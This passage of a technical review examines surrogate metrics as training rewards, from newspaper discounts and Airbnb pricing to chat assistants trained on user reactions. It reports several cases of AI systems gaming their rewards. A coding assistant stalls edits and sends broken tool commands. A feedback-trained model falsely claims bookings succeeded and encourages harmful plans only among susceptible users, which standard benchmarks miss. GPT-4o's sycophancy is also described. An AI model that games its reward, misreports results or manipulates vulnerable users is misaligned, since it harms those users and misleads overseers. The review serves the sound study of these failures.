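More ads don't always drive people away, either. Goli and colleagues cite a restaurant-search site where showing slightly fewer ads made no difference to usage, and a search engine where more prominent ads increased it. Stanford GSB's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes a 2017 search-engine experiment in which half of nearly 3 million users saw fewer of the most visible ads for two months. Only ads above a quality threshold could take those positions, so showing more of them may have been useful to people. This would fit Google's finding that users' response depends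 on ad quality. But the experiment was shorter than Google's and Pandora's, and some of the users' learning may have come after it ended.

### Search, pricing and games

Microsoft once deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant to see how people would react. Sigerson and colleagues report that users put more effort into refining their queries to finish the same task, but they gradually lost confidence in the service and came back less often.

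This makes the number of searches a dangerous surrogate. Suppose someone uses a search engine for 30 tasks a month and needs two queries for each, or 60 in total. If worse results raise this to 2.5 queries per task, the total rises to 75, a gain of 25%. If the person later brings only 22 tasks a month, the total falls to 55, 8% below where it started. A learner rewarded for searches in the first month would learn to make the results worse. Rewarding visits instead would remove that incentive, although early visits would reflect little of the harm. Bing is indirect evidence because people, rather than a learner, designed the degradation.

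Pricing tests can go wrong even if customers never change their habits. Airbnb recommends nightly prices to hosts, and its tests normally count revenue on the day a guest books rather than the day of the stay. *The Price is Right* (Le and Deng, 2023) explains how this can make a good pricing strategy look bad. In its example, the current model always charges $100 for the night of 1 May. A new model starts at $150 and drops to $100 if the night hasn't sold. The test runs for three weeks from 1 February.

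| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Booked during the three-week test | 3 nights, $300 | 1 night, $150 |
| Booked by 1 May | 4 nights, $400 | 4 nights, $450 |

The test shows a 50% loss for a strategy that eventually raises revenue by 12.5%. A second distortion arises because guests have already booked some of the treated group's nights at the old model's prices when the test starts. These are often the most desirable nights, and the new model can price only the rest. Le and Deng call the two distortions together "lead-day bias", after the number of days between the booking and the stay.

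Both effects appeared in a real test between December 2021 and April 2022. The new strategy charged about 2% more for early bookings and cut prices sharply as the stay approached. Early bookings showed a significant loss of revenue, which might have led Airbnb to stop the test, but the final estimate for stays in March was considerably better.

Le and Deng propose a correction based on

overall change in revenue = Σ wⱼ × (change in revenue from bookings made j days ahead)

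where wⱼ is the share of the control group's revenue that comes from bookings made j days ahead. In the example, the early bookings have a weight of 0.75 and a change of −50%, and the late ones a weight of 0.25 and a change of +200%, so the overall change is +12.5%. A team can estimate the weights from past bookings and extend the trend in the observed changes to the days it hasn't seen yet. To limit the second distortion, the team applies the new strategy only to nights far enough in the future that few have sold. Using bookings up to February, this method came close to the final result for March. That is a single experiment, and the method relies on the trend continuing through the last weeks before a stay, when the new strategy cuts its prices most.

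The Airbnb experiment is an indirect case in which a helpful change looked harmful. A learner rewarded for three weeks of revenue could make the opposite mistake. In the example, it might charge $80 and sell all four nights within the test. It would earn $320, which is more than the $300 the current model has earned by then but less than the $400 the current model eventually earns.

The evidence about games is weaker. Workshop participants said that hyper-monetization eventually lowers revenue, but Sigerson and colleagues cite no experiment that shows this, so the case is indirect and rests on practitioners' testimony. Participants also warned that short-run revenue may be a poor surrogate for long-run revenue wherever a platform can trade engagement for revenue.

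### Discounts at The Boston Globe

In the clearest direct case from these industries, optimizing a surrogate worked. Yang and colleagues trained a policy on a surrogate index at The Boston Globe and later checked it against what subscribers had paid.

The first experiment began in August 2018 with about 45,000 digital subscribers. The researchers randomly chose 806 of them, giving those who seemed likely to cancel a higher chance of being chosen, and cut their price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The surrogates were each subscriber's revenue over the following six months and the number of articles they read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections. An index fitted to older subscriber records used these surrogates to predict revenue over three years. The learner used the predictions to select 21% of subscribers for a discount.

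The second experiment, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers, of whom 5,688 got one of six offers:

- a thank-you email
- a $20 gift card
- a price of $5.99 a week for four weeks
- a price of $5.99 a week for eight weeks
- a price of $4.99 a week for eight weeks
- a price of $3.99 a week for eight weeks

The policy from the first experiment, with some added randomness, determined who got an offer, and the offer itself was chosen at random. A new policy trained on the results would split subscribers roughly equally among four options: nothing, the thank-you email, and each of the two $5.99 discounts. It would almost never use the gift card or the larger discounts.

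Yang and colleagues put the total gain from the two policies at $4–5 million over three years, compared with making no offers: $1.7 million in the first experiment ($40 per subscriber) and $2.8 million in the second ($30 per subscriber). These figures are the index's predictions of what the policies would have earned if the newspaper had applied them to everyone in the experiments, although the abstract calls the total a revenue impact. The researchers calculated the gain on subscribers held out from training, which protects against overfitting to the training sample but not against errors in the index.

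The stronger evidence comes from actual revenue over the 18 months after the first experiment began. The researchers repeated the training with an index that predicted 18-month revenue, and used the randomized data to estimate what each policy would have earned. Policies trained on an index with at least two months of surrogates earned significantly more than giving nobody a discount. With only one month of surrogates, the gain wasn't significant, perhaps because the discount lasted eight weeks, so nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up.

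Policies trained on short-term revenue did not detectably beat giving nobody a discount, even with six months of data. A discount immediately costs the newspaper up to $15.52 per subscriber (8 × $1.94) and pays off only if people stay longer than they would have without it. Short-term revenue includes the whole cost but only part of the benefit. These results suggest the index was the better guide, but the researchers compared each type of policy with the status quo, and a significant result for one and an insignificant result for the other don't prove that the two differ.

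### How strong the comparison is

Yang and colleagues also trained a policy directly on 18-month revenue, to see how much the newspaper would lose by using the surrogates. The index-trained policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than the revenue-trained one, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. They conclude that the two policies were statistically indistinguishable and that the data rule out large losses from relying on surrogates. Sigerson and colleagues, who include one of the Boston Globe researchers, cite the same result as evidence that a surrogate index can lead to good decisions, but say the comparison had low statistical power.

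Both statements can be true, depending on what counts as a large loss. The interval makes a loss above $24 per subscriber unlikely, but a $24 loss would come to about $1.1 million across 45,000 subscribers, which is large compared with a predicted three-year gain of $1.7 million. The comparison is imprecise because so few people got the discount. The researchers tested policies on a fifth of the subscribers, which would include only about 160 of the 806 people with discounts. The two policies also assigned the same treatment to 72% of subscribers, so only the remaining 28% can show a difference between them. That 28% would include about 45 of the 160 people with discounts, if they were typical of subscribers.

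The 72% agreement may be only slightly better than chance. If both policies gave discounts to 21% of subscribers, as the policy trained on three-year predictions did, choosing people at random would produce 67% agreement. But the policy trained on actual revenue learned from the same few discounts, so it probably fell short of the best possible policy too, and disagreeing with it isn't necessarily a mistake.

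### Why the index may have worked

The newspaper's learner had very little room to exploit the index. In the first experiment, it could only decide who got a single discount.

Discounts were also a familiar intervention. Newspapers often offer them to people who try to cancel, and Yang and colleagues included revenue among the surrogates partly because it would reflect them. If the older records contained many discounts, the index already reflected how subscribers behave during and after one, which makes comparability more plausible.

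The timing probably helped too. The discount ended after eight weeks and the surrogates covered another four months, so they captured how people reacted when the price went back up. The first six months of revenue are also part of the 18-month total, so the index had to predict only the remaining year.

Continued random exploration makes the method safer to keep using, though it can't explain the 18-month result, which comes from the first experiment. For the second experiment, the researchers retrained the policy on many random resamples of the data. If 70% of the retrained versions recommended an offer for a subscriber, that subscriber had a 70% chance of getting one. The newspaper therefore kept collecting data on choices that its current policy ranked second best. The researchers found some evidence that the relation between subscribers' characteristics and their revenue had changed between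 the two experiments, which is partly why they trained the new policy on the second experiment alone.

The check against actual revenue covers only the first experiment's discount. Under the policy from the second experiment, a quarter of subscribers get a thank-you email, and the evidence for sending it still comes from the index. An email that prompts people to read a few more articles could raise the index without making anyone more likely to stay subscribed.

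## Evidence from chat assistants trained on user reactions

A chat assistant's policy can choose any text as its intervention, whereas the Boston Globe's policies chose from a handful of offers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still differ in tone, length, accuracy and much else, and past experiments can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

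The available surrogates are users' reactions. Developers can see within minutes whether someone rates a reply or writes back, and within days whether the person returns. A common method is to train a reward model on old conversations to predict one of these reactions, rather than which of two answers people prefer. The old conversations show how people reacted to earlier versions of the assistant. If those versions rarely flattered users or hid mistakes, the data provide little evidence about what happens when an assistant does so often.

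An assistant can raise its reward in ways that a system choosing from a list of discounts can't. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding assistant on users' responses. According to a daily.dev summary of the post, users kept the assistant's edits 2.28% more often after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the assistant also learned to send broken commands to its tools, which avoided negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, since users can't reject an edit it never makes.

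### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where such training can lead without exposing real people to the results. They used four settings: therapy-style conversations, help with bookings, advice on whether to do something harmful, and political questions. The experiment went as follows:

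1. A language model with ordinary safety training, in most runs Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to users played by another language model.
2. The simulated users rated the conversations.
3. The researchers trained the assistant on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.
4. They repeated the process with the updated assistant until its ratings stopped rising.

The original assistant behaved well in almost every setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

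In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied how many users would reward the assistant for encouraging things like drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users did, the assistant learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else normal advice. This still happened when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

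An ordinary A/B test could easily miss harm to so few people. Suppose the assistant's behaviour lowered retention by 10 percentage points among the susceptible 2% and didn't affect anyone else's, so that overall retention fell by 0.2 points. If about half of users normally stay, the test would need roughly 500,000 people in each group for that fall to be two standard errors from zero. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, because with 2% of users susceptible, the trained assistant scored about the same as the original.

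Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both worked poorly. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even at 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the assistant's benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant steered people away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

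The experiment shows that a learner can find and target a small group whose feedback rewards harm, but not how common such feedback is, because the researchers designed the simulated users to give it, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. They also didn't validate the ratings against a long-term outcome or measure one afterwards.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

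Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, although none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Users in small A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

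The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably contributed, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but OpenAI's account doesn't isolate their effect.

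The A/B tests were also a weak check on the new reward because one of their measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward had trained the model to improve. A good result on that measure would show that the training had worked, but it would be little evidence that people would be better off later. OpenAI doesn't mention, in either of its two accounts, any check of whether past changes that improved ratings also improved satisfaction or retention months later. In the shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it says it focused "too much on short-term feedback" and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but doesn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

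The update's long-term effect is unknown because OpenAI withdrew it after only a few days. The company did so because of how the model behaved, not because people had stopped using ChatGPT. The episode shows that a developer may withdraw a model within days of release even though it passed short user tests, but it isn't evidence that higher ratings led to lower retention.

OpenAI said that problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

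### Love reactions at Meta

Meta has published much more detail about a similar reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant to attract "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. Of the published examples involving chat assistants, this is probably the closest to a direct case, because they checked the surrogate in two ways before training on it.

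In usage records, a 10-percentage-point higher share of Love reactions on a new user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days later, after adjusting for things like the number of messages sent. A reward model was then trained to predict the reactions. Across ten past versions of the assistant, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in each version's A/B test.

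Next they trained three versions of a new assistant. All three had a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight on the Love reward.

| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

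The reward model had correctly predicted that Love reactions would rise. But people often give them at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one, so the assistant learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained on the Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said "bye" in consecutive replies while the user was still writing.

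The correlation of 0.95 measured only how well the reward model predicted Love reactions. The evidence that Love reactions mattered for retention came from usage records, and that link may exist only because happier users give more Love reactions and also stay longer. Han and colleagues don't report retention for the three versions, so nobody outside Meta knows whether it rose or fell.

Even if the relation in the usage records were entirely causal, the expected benefit would be tiny. About 0.1% of messages got a heart, so a 28% increase brings the share to 0.128%. If the first-day measure is the share of a user's messages that got a heart, the increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Users' slight annoyance when the assistant says goodbye too early could easily outweigh that.

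### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters, did measure retention. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on past conversations. For each message, the chatbot generated four replies and sent the one with the highest score. In one experiment, the researchers compared three reward models with no reward model, using separate groups of new users over 30 days.

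| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All three raised both conversation length and retention, so there was no reversal. But a team choosing among them by conversation length would have made the ranking error described earlier and picked the one that helped retention least. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points. If those are standard errors, the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is about two standard errors, so the ranking of those two is likely correct but not certain.

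Irvine and colleagues chose conversation length because it seemed reasonable that people talk longer to a chatbot they enjoy, but they hadn't validated it on past experiments. People may also keep writing because they haven't found what they want, just as Bing's users kept searching when its results got worse. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, reports that the people with the longest conversations came back for fewer conversations, although this is only a correlation between users.

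Picking the best of four replies also optimizes the reward only weakly. On the scale used for reward-model overoptimization, it moves the policy a distance of about 0.8, compared with 2.4 for the best of 1,000. Chai's gains are therefore little evidence of what would happen if reinforcement learning optimized the same rewards much more strongly.

### Surrogates checked on live experiments

No published study appears to have validated a surrogate for a chat assistant on past experiments, trained the assistant to raise it, and then measured an outcome months later. Work from 2026 has come closer. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports sustained improvements in engagement over 15 versions of its chat models, but engagement in A/B tests is a short-term measure. Two other studies tested surrogates on live experiments, and both found that surrogates that had predicted well before didn't do so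 for every new kind of model.

In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that predicts whether a user will return within six hours. They ran each candidate version of a Meta assistant on a fixed set of conversations, scored its replies with the classifier, and compared the scores with engagement in seven-day A/B tests. The classifier confidently predicted the wrong direction in only eight of 286 early comparisons. The next batch included 22 comparisons between models from different capability tiers, and the classifier got the direction wrong in all 22.

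The new comparisons differed from most of the old ones, but nobody had trained a model to raise the classifier's score. The team had already used earlier experiments to fit a formula that combined the score with information such as the models' tiers, and this formula got all 22 right. In 113 later comparisons, it never predicted the wrong direction, while the classifier alone did so 31 times. Comparisons within an experiment can share a control group, so the 22 and 31 errors aren't all independent. Li and colleagues recommend using the formula to decide which candidates to test, and still using A/B tests to decide what to launch.

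The second study, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), did train an assistant. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues worked on Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They had a model that predicts from a whole conversation whether the user will return. In 16 live experiments, it predicted the correct direction of change in 86% of the comparisons where both the predicted and the real change were significant. They used the model to screen policies in simulated conversations, not as the reward.

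A single reply barely changes the chance that someone comes back days later. When researchers selected replies using only predicted return visits, the candidates' scores hardly differed, and predicted retention rose by 0.78 points. A reward combining 26 predicted behaviours, such as gaining an insight or showing appreciation, with weights the researchers chose by hand, raised it by 1.54 points.

They trained a policy on this combined reward and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 users per group. Retention rose by 2.15 percentage points at day 1 and 2.60 at day 7. Training on short-term signals succeeded here, but the validated model was used only for screening, and many companies would use day-7 retention as a surrogate, not as the long-term outcome.

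The screen failed seriously in simulation. One training method produced a policy whose replies collapsed into a repeated filler word, yet the validated model predicted that this policy would raise retention by 7.0 points, close to the 7.7 it predicted for the best policy. The model had been validated on live experiments comparing chatbots that the company was willing to deploy, which presumably didn't include one that repeated a filler word. Zhu and colleagues found the problem by reading the conversations and never released the policy, so its effect on real users is unknown.

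## Checking a surrogate before training on it

The developers of the Ash chatbot found the filler-word policy by reading its conversations after training had produced it. A company can find some problems before training, using experiments it has already run. The first check is the easiest, because it needs little more than a list of what the learner can do.

### Comparing the learner's options with past tests

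A surrogate's record is relevant to a learner only if the learner's interventions resemble those in the validation data, a condition called overlap. Chou and colleagues wanted a metric for judging changes inside the Netflix product, such as new recommendation algorithms, so they used 123 past tests of similar changes.

For a learner, the team would list everything the policy can vary and check whether past tests varied the same things, by similar amounts and through the same routes. To compare the amounts, the team can run the learner's most extreme options for a week and measure their effects on the surrogate against those in past tests. This comparison doesn't require long-term data.

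The size of the effect on the surrogate isn't enough by itself to show that an option is unlike past tests, as the likes example shows. Past tests typically moved likes by about 1%, so the learner's 4.1% would stand out. With a quarter of the effort, the learner would raise likes by only 1.0%, which looks ordinary, but it would still change the prompts almost five times as much as a typical past test did. The past slope would predict that retention rises by 0.10 points, but it would fall slightly. To notice this, the team has to record how much each option changes the prompts and the songs, as well as likes.

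A surrogate can pass this check and still have a poor record, because the check only tests whether the record is relevant. The check also misses any route that nobody thought to measure. No team could list every route for a chat assistant, because it can write almost anything.

### Direction across arms

Next, the team should check whether the arms that do best on the surrogate also do best on the long-term outcome, because the learner chooses between arms. Many teams check only whether users with high surrogate values have good long-term outcomes. That correlation across users can have the opposite sign from the correlation across arms.

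Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, make this the first step of a protocol they developed at Thumbtack, an online marketplace. The protocol is for contextual bandits whose long-term outcome arrives too late to train on:

1. Alignment: rank the arms by their average surrogate and by their average long-term outcome, and require a positive correlation between the rankings.
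2. Tool fit: check that choosing an arm for each user beats giving everyone the best single arm.
3. Learnability: check that users produce the reward often enough for the bandit to learn from it.
4. Estimation: check that the confidence intervals for a policy's value are wide enough.
5. Timing: work out how long the long-term result will take to arrive.

They tested the first step on synthetic data with arms whose true conversion rates ran from 10% to 30%. The surrogate was conversion plus noise and a bonus for each arm, which was largest for the worst arm. Users who converted had higher surrogate values than those who didn't, so the surrogate's correlation with conversion was +0.77 across users, but it was −1.0 across arms. A policy that maximized the surrogate gave everyone the 10% arm, which produced 50% fewer conversions than choosing at random and 67% fewer than the best arm.

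In a second version, the largest bonus went to the best arm. The correlation across users was +0.80, almost the same as before, but the correlation across arms was +1.0 and the policy found the best arm. The user-level correlation therefore couldn't be used to tell a surrogate that leads to the best arm from one that leads to the worst. Lee and colleagues designed these data to contain the problem, so the result shows that the check can work but doesn't show how often companies need it.

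Their second test used a public dataset of forest plots, where the task is to identify which of seven types of tree cover grows on each plot. They treated each type as an arm and a correct answer as the long-term outcome. The surrogate was a classifier's confidence in each type. Developers often give rare classes extra weight in training so that a classifier doesn't ignore them. In this test, a setting called γ controlled how much extra weight rare classes got. At γ = 2, a class that makes up 1% of the data gets 10,000 times its normal weight.

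| γ | Accuracy of the surrogate-maximizing policy, relative to the best fixed arm | Correlation across arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50% | +1.0 |
| 2 | −27% | +0.21 |
| 4 | −83% | −0.82 |

Lee and colleagues present this as a success for the arm-level test, because the correlation across arms was negative by γ = 3, when the correlation across individual plots was still +0.05. But at γ = 2 the correlation across arms was still positive, even though the policy was already 27% worse than always answering with the most common type, so a team that required only a positive sign would have gone ahead.

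One weakness of the test is that it averages over all users, while a contextual policy chooses for each user. Suppose there are five equally large groups of users and five messages, and each group has a different best message. Each group converts at 40% with its best message and at 15% with any other, so every message averages 20%. A policy trained on a surrogate that favors each group's best message would double conversion to 40%, while one trained on a surrogate that favors a wrong message for each group would reduce it to 15%. With either surrogate, all five messages could have the same average surrogate score and the same average conversion rate, so the correlation across arms would reflect only noise. Repeating the test within groups would help, though smaller groups give noisier averages.

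If a past experiment assigned arms at random and its long-term outcomes have arrived, the team can also estimate directly what a policy trained on the surrogate would have achieved. As in the refugee simulation, unbiased estimates are imprecise, because few users received the arm the policy would choose (about a fifth with five arms). Prediction models give narrower intervals, but these can miss the true value. On click records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, a model-based method put a policy's click rate between 0.438% and 0.474%, but the true rate was 0.420%. Methods that reweighted real outcomes gave intervals that included the true rate but were about 20 times as wide.

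The baseline for a policy that chooses an arm for each user should be the best single arm, not random choice. In a simulation where every user responded to the arms in the same way, such a policy still beat random choice by 11.6%, just by avoiding the bad arms.

### What happened at Thumbtack

Lee and colleagues then applied the protocol to a bandit that chose among about five push notifications. Its reward was a same-day user action, and the long-term outcome was conversion within 30 days. Users who took the action were more likely to convert, but across messages the rank correlation between the action and conversion was about −0.8, so the reward favoured the messages that converted worst. Measuring the action over a longer period made the correlation positive.

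Five arms are too few to establish much. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur in 8 of the 120 possible orderings (about 7%). Lee and colleagues report a wide confidence interval and call the deployment an anecdote. They still recommended removing the same-day reward, which seems sensible because there was weak evidence against it and no evidence across arms in its favour.

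After fixing their analysis, they used the protocol to choose a new reward and trained a bandit on it in a new test, again with five messages. A random 10% of traffic got a random message, which allowed a fair comparison. They report three findings:

- A one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days.
- Adding a component based on users' sessions roughly tripled the share of users who gave any signal, without changing the policy the bandit learned.
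- In the one segment of users where the messages really differed, the trained policy did 43% better than random assignment (z = 3.11).

The overall business result was null. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages being too similar in the segment that produced most of the conversions, since no reward can help a bandit choose between equally good options. Their explanation is plausible, but it weakens the first finding, because a ranking of nearly equal messages is mostly noise. They acknowledge this, and that the 43% comes from an exploratory subgroup.

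This is a direct case because the new reward had passed a check on earlier data and the company then measured conversions. But it doesn't show that the new reward helped or that the old one would have done harm. Testing either claim would require randomly assigning users to bandits trained on different rewards, which Lee and colleagues call the natural next experiment.

The third step of the protocol can conflict with the first. On the forest data, a bandit that received its reward every time learned faster than one that received the same reward 10% of the time, so Lee and colleagues recommend the most frequent reward that passes the alignment check. Frequent signals such as clicks are often easy to raise without helping anyone, so a team shouldn't accept a doubtful alignment result in exchange for faster learning.

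### Backtesting on many experiments

A company with many past tests can use all of them to estimate how much the long-term outcome would have improved if it had always followed the surrogate. Chou and colleagues do this by cross-validation, repeating the split described earlier. They divide the users in each test into, say, ten groups, use the surrogate to pick an arm based on nine of them, and measure that arm's long-term outcome in the tenth. They repeat this until each group has been held out once, then average the results over all tests.

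Besides the winner's curse, this removes correlated measurement error, the distortion from keener users landing in one arm by chance. A simple regression of long-term effects on short-term effects includes this error, because

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (2/M) × covariance of the two metrics across users

where M is the number of users in each arm. In the main simulation by Chou and colleagues, M is a million and both terms on the right equal 8 × 10⁻⁷, so half of the apparent relation is noise. Running more tests of the same size doesn't change that proportion.

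The error can also make a company choose the wrong surrogate. With the same sizes of effects and noise, metric A's true effects might have a correlation of 0.8 with the true long-term effects, while its values have a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome across users. For metric B, a clickbait measure, the first correlation might be 0 and the second 0.8. The estimated covariance is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for A and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for B, so B looks 60% better, although choosing arms by B would not improve the long-term outcome.

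Bibaut and colleagues measured the problem in 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they reduced each experiment to a million users, the slope of long-term effects on short-term effects was about 50% larger than with 15 million. Subtracting an estimate of the noise removed about 63% of the bias in the covariance. The problem isn't always serious. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* found that splitting the users barely changed the slope of plays on clicks in 15 other Netflix tests, which typically had about five million users in each arm.

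An extreme example is *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026), which proposes a validation tool. It reports that launch decisions based on early engagement agreed with the long-term outcome in 98.4% of cases, averaged across two datasets. But the 50 "experiments" in the first dataset are random splits of a single advertising trial, and the ads raised conversions in every split. The 30 in the second all compare personalized with random recommendations, and the long-term outcome favoured launching in 29 of them. Launching every time, without looking at any metric, would therefore have scored just as well. Amudala acknowledges that such splits lack the variety of real experiments.

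The correlation between the early and long-term effects across the 50 advertising splits was 0.42. Since every split tested the same ads on the same kind of users, the true effects were essentially identical, so this correlation must come almost entirely from measurement error. A validation set needs many different interventions, which splitting one experiment doesn't provide.

Netflix compared two rules for choosing which experiment arm to launch. The first picked the arm with the largest significant gain on a new surrogate, and the second also considered arms with a significant gain on the old surrogate. The second rule looked far better without cross-validation, but the two were about equal after cross-validation by splitting the users. The estimated 33% improvement over the existing rule had a p-value between 0.07 and 0.09, which is only moderate evidence that the improvement was real.

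A backtest can still overestimate how well a surrogate will work for a learner. It assumes that the gain from one launch doesn't depend on the others, which is less plausible when a learner keeps making changes in the same direction. It also tests the surrogate only under weak selection, because each past experiment had just a few arms. A team could make the backtest stricter by using some of the users to rank all past arms together on the surrogate, then using the remaining users to check the long-term effects of the top few percent. If these arms do worse than the relation between the surrogate and long-term effects across all arms predicts, the surrogate is probably unsafe to maximize.

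Bigger experiments don't make an imperfect surrogate safe either. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* simulated changes that have no effect on the long-term outcome and found that a rule based only on the surrogate launches more of them as the experiments get larger. With unlimited users, the rule would launch half of them, because it would detect every change that truly raises the surrogate.

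### Taking an index apart

When the surrogate is an index, the team should also examine its components. Schultzberg says teams usually choose the inputs to lifetime-value models for their correlation with long-term outcomes, and rarely ask which inputs product teams might end up optimizing. That question matters even more when the index is a learner's reward.

For each component, the team can estimate how far the learner could raise it without benefiting users, and multiply that by the component's coefficient. In the index from the first section, comments have a low coefficient but are easy to produce, as the pop-up showed. Active days are harder to inflate, but each extra active day in week one counts as 8 days over six months. A misleading notification that added just 0.03 active days per user in that week would raise the index by 0.24 days, more than either the pop-up or the ranking change.

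Short experiments can replace these guesses. A week-long test of an animated like button would show how much likes rise when nothing else about the service improves. Running the test longer would also show what happens to retention.

Existing data can sometimes show how optimizing a surrogate will go wrong. Someone who looked at which messages in Meta's training data got hearts could have predicted that the assistant would say goodbye early.

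Removing a component that is easy to inflate may sacrifice little of the possible gain. If the music service dropped likes and rewarded only completed songs, its learner would put all its effort into better songs. Retention would rise by 0.10 points, compared with 0.11 for the best possible choice.

Schultzberg also recommends showing product teams what goes into the index and tracking the components separately, since a rise in only one of them is suspicious. This is sensible, though he gives no data on how often it catches a problem. Separate tracking would miss a change that inflates several components at once, such as a notification that brings people back and prompts them to comment.

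### Interventions that don't exist yet

All these checks rely on interventions someone has already tried or at least thought of. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use a surrogate to judge a new drug. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox: a higher surrogate value never goes with a worse outcome, the treatment doesn't lower the surrogate anywhere in its distribution, and the treatment does no harm among patients with the same surrogate value.

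*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) points out that researchers can test such conditions only in the earlier study, because the new one has no long-term outcomes. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) calls it "arguably, irrelevant" whether the conditions held in the earlier study, since researchers already know whether the treatment helped there.

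One proposal is to estimate the risk of a reversal, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the outcome. Researchers fit the relation between surrogate and outcome in completed studies, generate many variations on it, and apply each to the surrogate values from the new study. The estimated risk is the share of variations in which the treatment does harm. Researchers base the size of the variations on the differences between past studies, or choose it themselves if there is only one. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) similarly checks whether a surrogate stays aligned with the outcome across a specified set of departures from the original data.

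These methods are more cautious than assuming the relation stays the same, but a learner may go beyond any variation that past studies suggest. Hsiao and colleagues describe a related measure, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that makes harm to the outcome unlikely. In the likes example, past tests would put this threshold at just under a 0.5% rise in likes, ignoring sampling noise and allowing a margin of two standard deviations. The learner's choice raises likes by about nine times that much, yet retention falls. No past test included an intervention like this one, and the team can't test it until training has produced it.

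## Limiting and correcting the learner

Besides checking the surrogate before training, a team can keep the learner close to what the company has already tried, or bring the long-term outcome back into training.

### Penalizing distance from the starting policy

Developers of chat assistants often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier. The learner then maximizes

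E[S] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where S is the surrogate, π the new policy, π₀ the starting policy and λ the price of moving away. The policy that maximizes this gives each output x a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × exp(S(x) / λ)

Outputs with high surrogate scores become more likely, and anything the starting policy never does stays at zero.

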